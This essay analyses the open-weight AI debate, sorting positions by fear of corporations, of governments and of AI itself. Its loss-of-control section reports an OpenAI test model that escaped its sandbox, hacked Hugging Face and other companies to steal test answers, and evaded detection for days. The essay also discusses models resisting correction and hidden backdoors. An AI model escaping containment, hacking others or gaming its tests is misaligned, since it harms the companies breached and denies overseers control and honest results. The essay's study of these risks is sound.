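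Krikorian concedes much of her case. He thinks power is moving from the model to the *harness*, the software around it that determines what an AI application can access, remember and do. He compares users with farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software. If a company's assistant holds years of someone's records and habits, an equally good open model won't make it easy to leave. He advises developers to build on open harnesses, store the accumulated information in a portable form and keep a second model ready for use. O'Reilly similarly argues that opening the means of access to a user's context would open the market whether the model's weights were open or closed. If that is right, open weights are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for competition.

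Running a model locally is a more complete answer for people who can manage it. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phone without a signal. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. No distant company can read the farmers' photographs, raise the price of the diagnosis or withdraw the model. But the farmers' independence does not weaken Google or OpenAI. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a check on a company should protect individual customers from it or make it less dominant.

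The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Depending on a downloaded model is milder than depending on a subscription, because the model can't be switched off from Beijing. But users still inherit the company's choices, which they can't examine, and wait for the same company to produce the next version.

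A third group accepts Widder, Whittaker and West's diagnosis and wants to supply what open weights alone don't provide. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues for public infrastructure and institutions to deliver open models and govern them in the public interest. Konwinski's research commons is a similar idea, though he expects it to remain poorer than the largest private companies. In Switzerland, a public consortium has already trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. This addresses the first step of the mechanism directly but does less about distribution, since people still have to choose the public model over the assistant already built into their software.

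### Whom open source freed

Supporters of open models often appeal to the history of software. Howard points out that nearly every website runs on open source programs. Siegel (2026), who argued about free software in the 1980s with the movement's founder, Richard Stallman, sees the fight over AI as the same fight.

Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, thinks the history is less encouraging. He says the free software movement set out to give freedom to computer users but ended up giving it to developers.

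In the first decades of computing, users and programmers were often the same people. Laboratories wrote programs for the machines they bought or modified the ones that came with them, and manufacturers commonly supplied the source code. Bell Labs licensed the Unix operating system for as little as $150 to universities, which changed it to suit their work. Access to the code gave these users control because they could program. Most computer users today can't, so the right to change a program gives them little control over it.

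Kelkar doesn't consider this a betrayal, because sharing code is only a means, and it came to serve a different end as the world around open source changed. He sees the same risk for researchers who want an alternative to the large AI companies. They agree on open weights and a way for many people to contribute, but they want different things from them.

Idah observes in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that the largest fortunes Linux produced went to companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, which no longer had to rent an operating system. Millions of smaller businesses gained too. But anyone who supported open source to limit corporate power would have to accept that it also helped build some of the most powerful corporations in the world.

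Open weights could repeat this. Few chatbot users will download a model with trillions of parameters. More likely, a business will run it for them, and that business can read their messages, refuse their requests and raise its prices. Users gain a choice of supplier, which helps if switching is easy, but the supplier has the freedom to modify the model. The parallel is imperfect because small models can already run on ordinary phones, and users can give them instructions in plain language without knowing how to program.

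### One fear, two judgements

Howard and Whittaker fear much the same companies but judge openness differently because they disagree about where those companies get their power. Howard thinks it comes mainly from exclusive possession of a model, so publishing the weights would take it away. Whittaker thinks it comes from data centres, data and access to customers, so publishing the weights would leave it largely intact and may even extend it, by getting more people to build on the company's work.

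These two people disagree about facts, and evidence could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could check whether closed developers cut their prices after a comparable open model appears, and whether their customers leave. But these facts are more about markets than about how models and attacks work, so beliefs about them aren't quite technical beliefs in the sense used here. Comparing people's fears with their technical beliefs alone would therefore miss what separates these two.

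The split between Whittaker and Howard suggests that a fear of corporations doesn't by itself make someone an advocate of open weights. It is weaker evidence about which government policies people with that fear would support. Whittaker argues that openness achieves too little, but she doesn't ask anyone to restrict it. She and Howard might well both oppose a government ban on open weights, though they would probably disagree about whether the government should promote open weights as a remedy for monopoly.

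## The fear of governments

The fear of governments covers at least three separate worries, because governments compete with each other over AI, use it, and may force companies to cut off customers. An American official may worry that China will overtake the United States. A dissident in Iran may worry that the police will read her plans. A hospital in France may worry that the US government will have a model it relies on switched off. All three fear a state, but the official may want to restrict the same Chinese open model that the dissident and the hospital want to download.

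### A rival state pulls ahead

People who fear a rival state used to worry mainly that open models would give away their own country's work, the concern CSET described. That concern has become less pressing because the strongest open models since 2025 have come from Chinese developers, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. China has little to gain from an American open model that is worse than its own.

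The worry in Washington is now largely about Americans and others using Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the best case for it by comparing these models with the telecoms equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold around the world. In this account, China gives the weights away and sells the products around them, and users come to depend on China. For example, a health ministry in a poor country might build its records system on a free Chinese model, then rent Chinese cloud servers and train its staff on Chinese tools. The ministry would always have its copy of the weights, but replacing everything around it would be slow and expensive, which would give China some leverage.

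President Xi Jinping has made open models part of China's diplomacy. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and presented China as a provider of public goods. The day before, 29 countries had founded a new AI organisation headquartered there. This is good evidence that China wants influence through open models, but weaker evidence that it will get it, since a country that dislikes the terms can keep its copy of a model and hire someone else to run it.

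American officials considered several restrictions in 2025, according to anonymous sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- The Commerce Department thought about adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their technology without a licence.
- The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
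- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese developers' technology.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all of these. The idea of a ban came back in July 2026, after some of its opponents had left and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.

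Some people in this argument feared the leading closed developers as well as China. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused these companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that the companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thinks the administration is more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

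If Chan is right, the episode gives some support to the claim that people's stances depend on whom they fear. Officials in one government, with access to much the same information, seem to have split according to whether China or an American monopoly worried them more. But one source described an effort to draw attention to possible backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model. Officials who favoured restrictions may simply have held a different technical belief, that backdoors were more likely.

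The same rivalry leads other people to want more open models, as long as they are American. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, says open models benefit startups, organisations with sensitive data and academic researchers. It adds that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in research, and it calls for the leading ones to be American. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

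Sharma's mechanism could also work for the United States. If free weights create lasting influence, the country has a reason to give some away. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, warns that shutting down American open-weight development risks "getting the answer backward" for this reason. A Brookings article also opposes banning Chinese models, because a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. This strategy depends on someone building American models and giving them away, but Axios describes powerful American alternatives to the Chinese models as "limited at best".

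### Distillation

The administration's main complaint about Chinese developers in 2026 concerned *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. The technique is common, and companies use it on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

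In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions for this, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the companies' development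 strategy.

TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said Beijing attaches great importance to intellectual property. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, prompted by unease about China's progress and especially its open models.

It is unclear how much Moonshot could have copied from Fable 5, which was publicly available for about three days in June and two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. That may have been long enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, but those answers could hardly account for all of such a large model's training. The agencies' broader accusation doesn't depend on this case, because it covers more than two years and many American models.

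Distillation has little bearing on whether American developers should publish their weights, because the models being copied are closed. It matters politically because it lets the administration act against Chinese companies without opposing openness. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios praises legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions and Entity List designations for the covert, large-scale kind. They object to how Moonshot made its model, and their objection would apply equally if Moonshot had not released the weights.

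By August the administration had a framework for companies to voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework excluded open models, and Axios described the question of Chinese open models as "far from resolved". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, Chinese or American, open or closed, pass safety tests before companies can offer it on the American market.

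In November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from getting round export controls by renting American chips abroad. If it works, it will slow China's next models whether or not their developers publish the weights. Someone could support the rule out of fear of China and have no particular view on openness.

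### A government watches its own people

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, November 2026) argues that open models help protect dissidents. Alex Gladstein, who wrote it, works with the Human Rights Foundation to help activists use AI. He imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her questions go to a company's servers, where the company can read them, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Gladstein says big AI companies will comply with official requests in some countries to stay in business there. If the dissident instead runs an open model on her own laptop, no company has a record to hand over. She also doesn't need a credit card from a bank an AI company trusts, which many people under authoritarian governments lack.

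Companies' measures against private misusers strengthen his argument. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A government looking for the dissident would find the same records useful.

How exposed a user is depends on where she lives. Gladstein's examples are Iran, India and Thailand. An American company with many customers in India has more reason to comply with a request from the Indian government than with one from the Iranian government. In Iran, she may have more trouble getting an account at all.

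He also describes what activists have built by talking to AI agents, including online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These projects show that AI is useful to activists, but they less clearly support the case for local models, because Gladstein admits that a model small enough for a phone is too weak to run the assistants activists need. A more capable model may require a rented server, whose owner is another company that a government can approach. Running the model locally also doesn't help if the police seize the laptop or infect it with spyware. And a government can block a site like Hugging Face, although Gladstein says that no one can stop you from downloading a model there.

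Authoritarian governments can download the same weights, which is a harder problem for his argument. He himself says that such states, particularly China, use AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. A security ministry could run an open model on its own servers with no foreign company watching. Unlike the dissident, it also has intercepted messages and the computers to process millions of them, so the same model that helps her write a better leaflet can help the ministry read what everyone writes.

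The owner of a closed model sometimes refuses a government. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department then designated it a "supply-chain risk". The department could punish Anthropic but still needed its cooperation to use Claude, whereas it could have run an open model without anyone's cooperation. People who fear state surveillance therefore have some reason to prefer closed models, if they trust the company to refuse.

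The best reply on Gladstein's behalf compares what each side could do without open weights. China has capable AI developers, and its security services can presumably get what they want from them, so published American weights add little to its surveillance. A dictatorship without an AI industry would gain more from open weights, although it might be able to buy a surveillance system from abroad. The dissident has no comparable alternative. This makes it plausible that withholding weights would hurt her more than it would hurt the most capable police states, but it doesn't show who has gained more so far.

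Gladstein's position also shows that people who fear the Chinese government can take different stances on open models. He names China as the leading example of AI-powered repression, and an American official who wants to ban Chinese models might do the same. But such a ban would take away many of the best models that a dissident could run privately.

### A foreign government cuts off access

On 12 June 2026, the US government gave people outside the country a new reason to worry about closed models. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before providing it or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's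 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than at chips.

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but by its account the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders check either side's claims. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic itself, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". If so, people in other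 countries lost access to the models because of a dispute between the administration and Anthropic.

On 26 June the department allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls a few days later. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, which gave the government more say over future models than it had before the dispute.

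The interruption lasted little more than two weeks, but it gave Europeans a concrete example of an old worry, that the United States could cut off their access to American technology. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council writes that this American "kill switch" has materialised. It cites precedents from other software: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The council warns that keeping data and computing power in France would not prevent a shutdown of American services.

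The council proposes an open European AI industry and objects to growing distrust of open-weight models. It blames the distrust partly on large technology companies, which it says exaggerate the danger so that only a few firms may hold the best technology. Fear of the US government and fear of corporations are hard to separate here, because an American company controls access and an American official can order it to cut that access off.

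The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects statements from European researchers who reacted with similar alarm but proposed different remedies. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade. His remedy doesn't require open models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers, because nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights. The three disagree mainly about what Europe can build.

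Chinese developers and officials offer an alternative to American models. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and cited the order as proof that American models were unreliable. According to the privacy association IAPP, Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But China could restrict access to its models too. Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a possible compromise in which China keeps its good-enough models open and restricts access to the most advanced.

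Even then, a country that had already downloaded the weights would lose only the next version. This is the best argument for openness as protection against a foreign government, and it holds even if the open model is somewhat worse. A hospital may reasonably choose a model that is six months behind if nobody can take it away.

Others accept this argument but think that downloading weights is only part of the solution. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), Franco Giandana Gigena of the digital rights group Access Now calls openness a path to long-term independence. The Centre for Future Generations says that open models will benefit Europe's sovereignty only if Europe also invests in safety infrastructure and governance standards. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", in which middle powers would pool their purchasing power and build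 on open models and varied hardware. It describes this as viable only if enough of them can agree on common standards.

### What a ban could reach

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (November 2026) asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Other writers disagree about whether a government could implement a ban. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. An article in Tech Policy Press argues instead that people need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that American law reaches all of these companies. Khawam similarly thinks export controls can still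 work after a developer loses control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

A ban could apply at several points, and it would be much easier to enforce at some than at others:

- **Publication:** A government can forbid its own developers to release weights. The United States can't do this to Moonshot.
- **Hosting sites:** Hugging Face would have to delete its copies, which would mainly stop casual users.
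- **Cloud companies:** These could refuse to run a banned model, which matters most for models too large to run at home.
- **Businesses and public bodies:** Procurement rules and liability would persuade most of them to stop using the model, because they have lawyers and reputations to protect.
- **Private copies:** Police would have to find files on individual computers.

Whether a ban is enforceable enough therefore depends on what its supporters fear. If they want to stop American industry from depending on China, they only need law-abiding companies to comply, and a ban could probably achieve that. It would not stop the Chinese government from using Chinese models. A repressive government that wanted to keep open models from dissidents would have to search for private copies. This is difficult, but its police already do similar work.

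An American ban on a Chinese model could still affect Europeans. A French company that ran Kimi K3 on Amazon's servers might lose it as suddenly as it lost Fable 5. Open weights protect a country from the American government only if the country has saved its own copies and can run them on computers that no American company controls.

| Version of the fear | Mechanism | Stance on open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
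| A rival state pulls ahead | Other countries, and American companies, come to depend on Chinese models | Restrict Chinese open models, promote American ones, or both |
| A government spies on or silences its own people | Officials get users' questions from the company that runs a closed model | Keep open models legal, and make capable ones small enough to run privately |
| A foreign government cuts off access | An order to the developer switches off a closed model abroad | Promote open models and the domestic computing power to run them, though some prefer contracts for access to closed models |

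## The fear of the AI itself

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through previously unknown security flaws, then hacked Hugging Face and several other companies to steal answers to the test it was taking. Nobody had asked it to, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days, according to *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. People who fear loss of control worry that a much more capable model will do something similar and that nobody will be able to stop it. This model was closed, so keeping weights private isn't enough to prevent such incidents.

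Keeping a model's weights private can make an incident with a rogue model easier to end. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the rogue model had been permanently deactivated. If its weights had been public, other people would have had copies that OpenAI couldn't switch off. Two members of Congress responded to the incident with a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that an open-weight model can't have a kill switch, and that the bill in effect exempts open models.

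The older argument against openness is about an earlier stage, when developers are still racing to build the dangerous system.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander worried more about an AI that no one could control than about a malicious person controlling one. He was writing days after OpenAI's founders promised to share their work with everyone. When an interviewer asked them whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Sam Altman answered that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people would contain him. Alexander wrote that if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), that would already be better than humanity had any right to expect.

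One critic of open AI imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who need not wish anyone harm but just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start even. The hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the finished system while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless person in the world then determines how fast everyone moves.

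This story relies on two technical beliefs. The first is that AI might go from far below human ability to far above it within weeks, which is called a *hard takeoff*. Alexander noted that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers had found a few basic principles, the rest might only require making the system bigger. The second belief is that AI is hard to control. An AI might end up with goals its makers didn't intend, understand that they didn't intend them, and resist correction anyway.

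Even in 2015, Alexander's opposition to openness explicitly depended on how AI would develop. He accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would be a sensible way to stop anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one to have an AI.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted much of this in an early email quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. But he specified someone with an "overwhelming amount of hardware", a condition missing from Alexander's version.

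### Bostrom's distinctions

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first long academic treatment of the question. It mostly uses "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, but it also considers openness about data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. It doesn't list trained weights, so its conclusions apply to them only where publishing weights has the same effects as the kinds of openness it covers.

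In the short term, he thinks openness is good because more people can use existing techniques cheaply. The medium-term effect is less clear. Companies may invest less in research if they can't keep the results to themselves, but researchers also waste less effort duplicating each other's work. He guesses that the net effect is still positive.

His main worry about the long term is that openness would narrow the gaps between competitors. Suppose a developer has finished a very powerful AI and needs six more months to make it controllable. It can stop and do the work if it has a year's lead, but if its lead is only a month, stopping means letting someone less careful overtake it. A safety measure that makes the AI much slower causes the same problem.

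More competitors also make it more likely that one of them is reckless. If each developer near the frontier independently had a 5 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14 percent with three developers and 64 percent with twenty.

Bostrom reaches different verdicts on different kinds of openness:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
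| --- | --- |
| Code and science | Good for now, but could later tighten the race and make it impossible to pause |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |

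A developer might publish its code now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom thinks this could secure the early benefits without the later drawbacks. But a developer that can stop at any time hasn't credibly promised to share advanced AI, and that promise was a main reason for wanting openness.

He also shows that people could agree on all of this, including whom to fear and how models work, and still disagree about openness because of their values. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a reason to want superintelligence soon, in case it can greatly extend their lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about avoiding extinction, even if that means waiting.

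### Openness as a way to keep control

People who feared loss of control disagreed about openness from the start. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported this disagreement within the AI safety community and said that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and determine its values.

EleutherAI is the clearest example of a group that feared the AI and published weights partly for that reason. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's closed language model. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* calls AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important. The group thinks the first AI powerful enough to transform the world may be a scaled-up language model, and argues that researchers therefore need to study these models before they become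 dangerous. Some of that work, such as finding out what happens inside a model, requires the weights. Small models aren't always enough, because some abilities appear only in large ones.

The group was confident that a model like GPT-3 was safe to release because GPT-3 already existed and no AI had taken over. The group also thought that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 had come from the paper describing it, which showed other developers how simple such a model was to build. But the group would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 360 times as many as Kimi K3, because nobody could know what it could do.

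The argument from GPT-3's harmlessness gets weaker as models improve. A closed model that has done no harm while its developer monitors it and can switch it off might still do harm once thousands of people run it without safeguards. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to danger, because a newer model can be far more capable than an older one of the same size.

The releases have at least produced a lot of research. EleutherAI counts more than 200 papers from its work. Its Pythia models come with intermediate versions so that researchers can study how a model changes during training. EleutherAI now studies deception in models and develops safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. It is harder to say how much safer any of this has made AI.

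EleutherAI fears corporations as well as AI. It supports open weights partly because it objects to leaving decisions about the technology to the employees of a handful of companies. Leahy later helped found Conjecture, a company that works on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and keeps its research private by default. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because EleutherAI had argued for publishing particular models rather than everything.

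Bostrom gives another reason to involve outsiders. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities, which they can test more objectively, so safety work may gain more from outside scrutiny. He wants developers to get this help without revealing too much that would speed up the race. Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that might achieve this, which is to let selected researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online. He warns against sending researchers download links, as Meta did with LLaMA. Selective access could meet an alignment researcher's needs, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts the company, because the company would choose the researchers.

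Altman makes the other argument for openness, that many AIs will keep any one of them in check. Bostrom doubts this, pointing out that having many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same template may all have the same flaw, and openness encourages developers to use the same template. Everyone who adapts the open-weights model Kimi K3, for example, starts from an identical file. Bostrom says the argument could work if the AIs had different goals and none was strong enough to seize control alone or with allies. There would probably also have to be a state powerful enough to enforce the law among them.

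### What changed Alexander's mind

By August 2026 Alexander was neutral on open weights, although he still feared an AI takeover and wanted people to act in advance to prevent one.

In a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander explains that he and other early critics of OpenAI's openness "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, in which case anyone with an open model could become their own frontier lab. On his current view, Dr. Amoral can still download Dr. Good's work but lacks the data centre needed to build the next version.

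Alexander's other reason is that he expects closed models to keep their lead over open ones, which he puts at about six months. If developers align closed models while open ones remain dangerous, people will have six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models, and he expects defenders to keep an advantage after that. If nobody can align the closed models either, the danger will come first from the leading companies, and restricting open weights will do little to reduce it.

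Alexander's new belief about computing power had already appeared in a reply to his original essay. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. Hibbard supported open source AI and wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, so he and Alexander seem to have differed in whom they feared as well as in what they believed about computing power.

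Both of Alexander's reassurances have weaknesses. Six months is exactly how long the safety work takes in Bostrom's example, so there would be no margin. A lead over open models also doesn't let a company pause if another closed developer is only weeks behind. And computing power may become less of an obstacle. MIRI, which wants to ban superintelligence, warns in its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty that better algorithms and hardware will make it easier over time to train a potentially lethal AI. Z.ai's success in fine-tuning GLM-5.2, described earlier, is another reason for doubt.

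Other people who fear a takeover have taken up the same questions:

- **danielms:** In a post from November 2026, danielms, in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, says that current open models can't start improving themselves, and that smaller labs lack the computing power to use them for this. He wants governments to stop frontier development and doesn't think this requires a ban on open weights. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models.
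- **Mowshowitz:** He thinks sufficiently advanced open models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, because users can remove any restriction. Once such models are public, he expects people either to lose control or to keep it through some degree of mass surveillance. He admits that the level at which models become this dangerous has proved higher than he expected.
- **Kokotajlo and a critic:** *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He suggests that by the time a small lab releases an open equivalent of a leading model from a year earlier, an "army of superintelligences" will be able to deal with anyone who misuses it. The post's author answers that this would take worldwide surveillance, which no country could realistically impose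 alone, and that nobody has a plan for loss of control in open models. Yet the author doesn't support regulating open source AI today, and values open models as a check on power.

Danielms and Alexander both believe that scarce computing power limits the takeover risk from open models, and neither wants to campaign against them. Mowshowitz is less reassured and opposes opening the most advanced models. The February post is an exception to this pattern, because it rejects the claim that closed models' lead is reassuring but still opposes regulation for now. In this small group, people who share a fear of the AI itself disagree partly because their technical beliefs differ.

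Alexander's case is the most informative because it follows one person over time. He kept his fear of AI but changed his technical beliefs, and his stance changed in the direction the new beliefs suggested. If his account is accurate, anyone guessing his stance from his fear alone would have been wrong in at least one of the two years.

But this is his own explanation, written more than ten years after the original essay, and his beliefs about computing weren't the only ones that had changed. In 2015 he was relaxed about corporate power. He wrote that even Google taking over the world would be nowhere near as bad as the probable destruction of the human race. By 2026 he thought open weights might determine whether people lived as free yeomen or as "corporate serfs". He seems to have grown more afraid of corporations while remaining just as afraid of AI, and that could also have made him more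 sympathetic to openness.

The question had also changed. In 2015 he was asking whether a laboratory should publish its research, and in 2026 whether people worried about AI should use up their political influence campaigning for a ban on open weights. Someone could answer no to both without changing their mind. His case therefore shows that a fear of AI doesn't determine a person's stance on open models, but it can't show how often technical beliefs do.

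### What AI safety organisations ask for

Alexander says that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, and that he knows of none that makes opposing them central to its activism. He adds that a few have proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but that they treat this as a side effect.

MIRI's draft treaty fits that description. It would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times that. It would also require any cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, to be kept in monitored facilities. The summary doesn't mention open weights, but nobody could train a new leading model, whether open or closed, which makes sense if the AI would be dangerous wherever it ran.

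PauseAI's *FAQ* similarly asks for a ban on more powerful general-purpose systems until developers can prove them safe and they are under democratic control, and doesn't discuss open weights. But PauseAI's longer proposal, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, would also limit the publication of training algorithms, which is the openness about science that worried Bostrom. This limit would affect open source AI more directly than open weights, because a developer can publish weights without explaining how it trained them.

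The Future of Life Institute republished Alexander's essay the day it appeared in December 2015. Its July 2026 newsletter covered the OpenAI incident and a letter from AI company employees asking for ways to slow development, but not the industry's letter that month defending open weights. The omission is consistent with quiet neutrality, though one newsletter is weak evidence of an organisation's position.

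These three organisations campaign against superintelligence, and their proposals target training rather than release. They are too few to show what most safety organisations think, and others are clearly not neutral on release. In *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system in which developers could release the weights of more capable models only after showing that the models were safe enough. It has also warned the EU against simply applying the usual arguments for open source to advanced AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the 2023 case for withholding some models, though mainly out of concern about misuse. EleutherAI, by contrast, treats publishing models as part of its safety work.

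## The technical questions on which each camp's conclusion depends

Scott Alexander changed his mind partly because of a belief about computing power. More people's conclusions depend on four other technical questions: how much an open model adds to what attackers already have, whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, how far open models trail closed ones, and whether safeguards can survive modification. Researchers know more about all four than they did in 2023, but the same answer can lead two people to opposite conclusions if they fear different actors.

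### What an open model adds

An open model that explains how to pick a lock adds little to the risk of burglary, because plenty of videos already explain it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, want people to judge open models by this kind of comparison. They measure an open model's *marginal risk* against closed models, the internet and existing tools. To estimate it, an analyst goes through six steps:

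1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six didn't show that open models had increased the danger, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

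The paper then applied the method to two threats. It judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use models too. It judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use the result.

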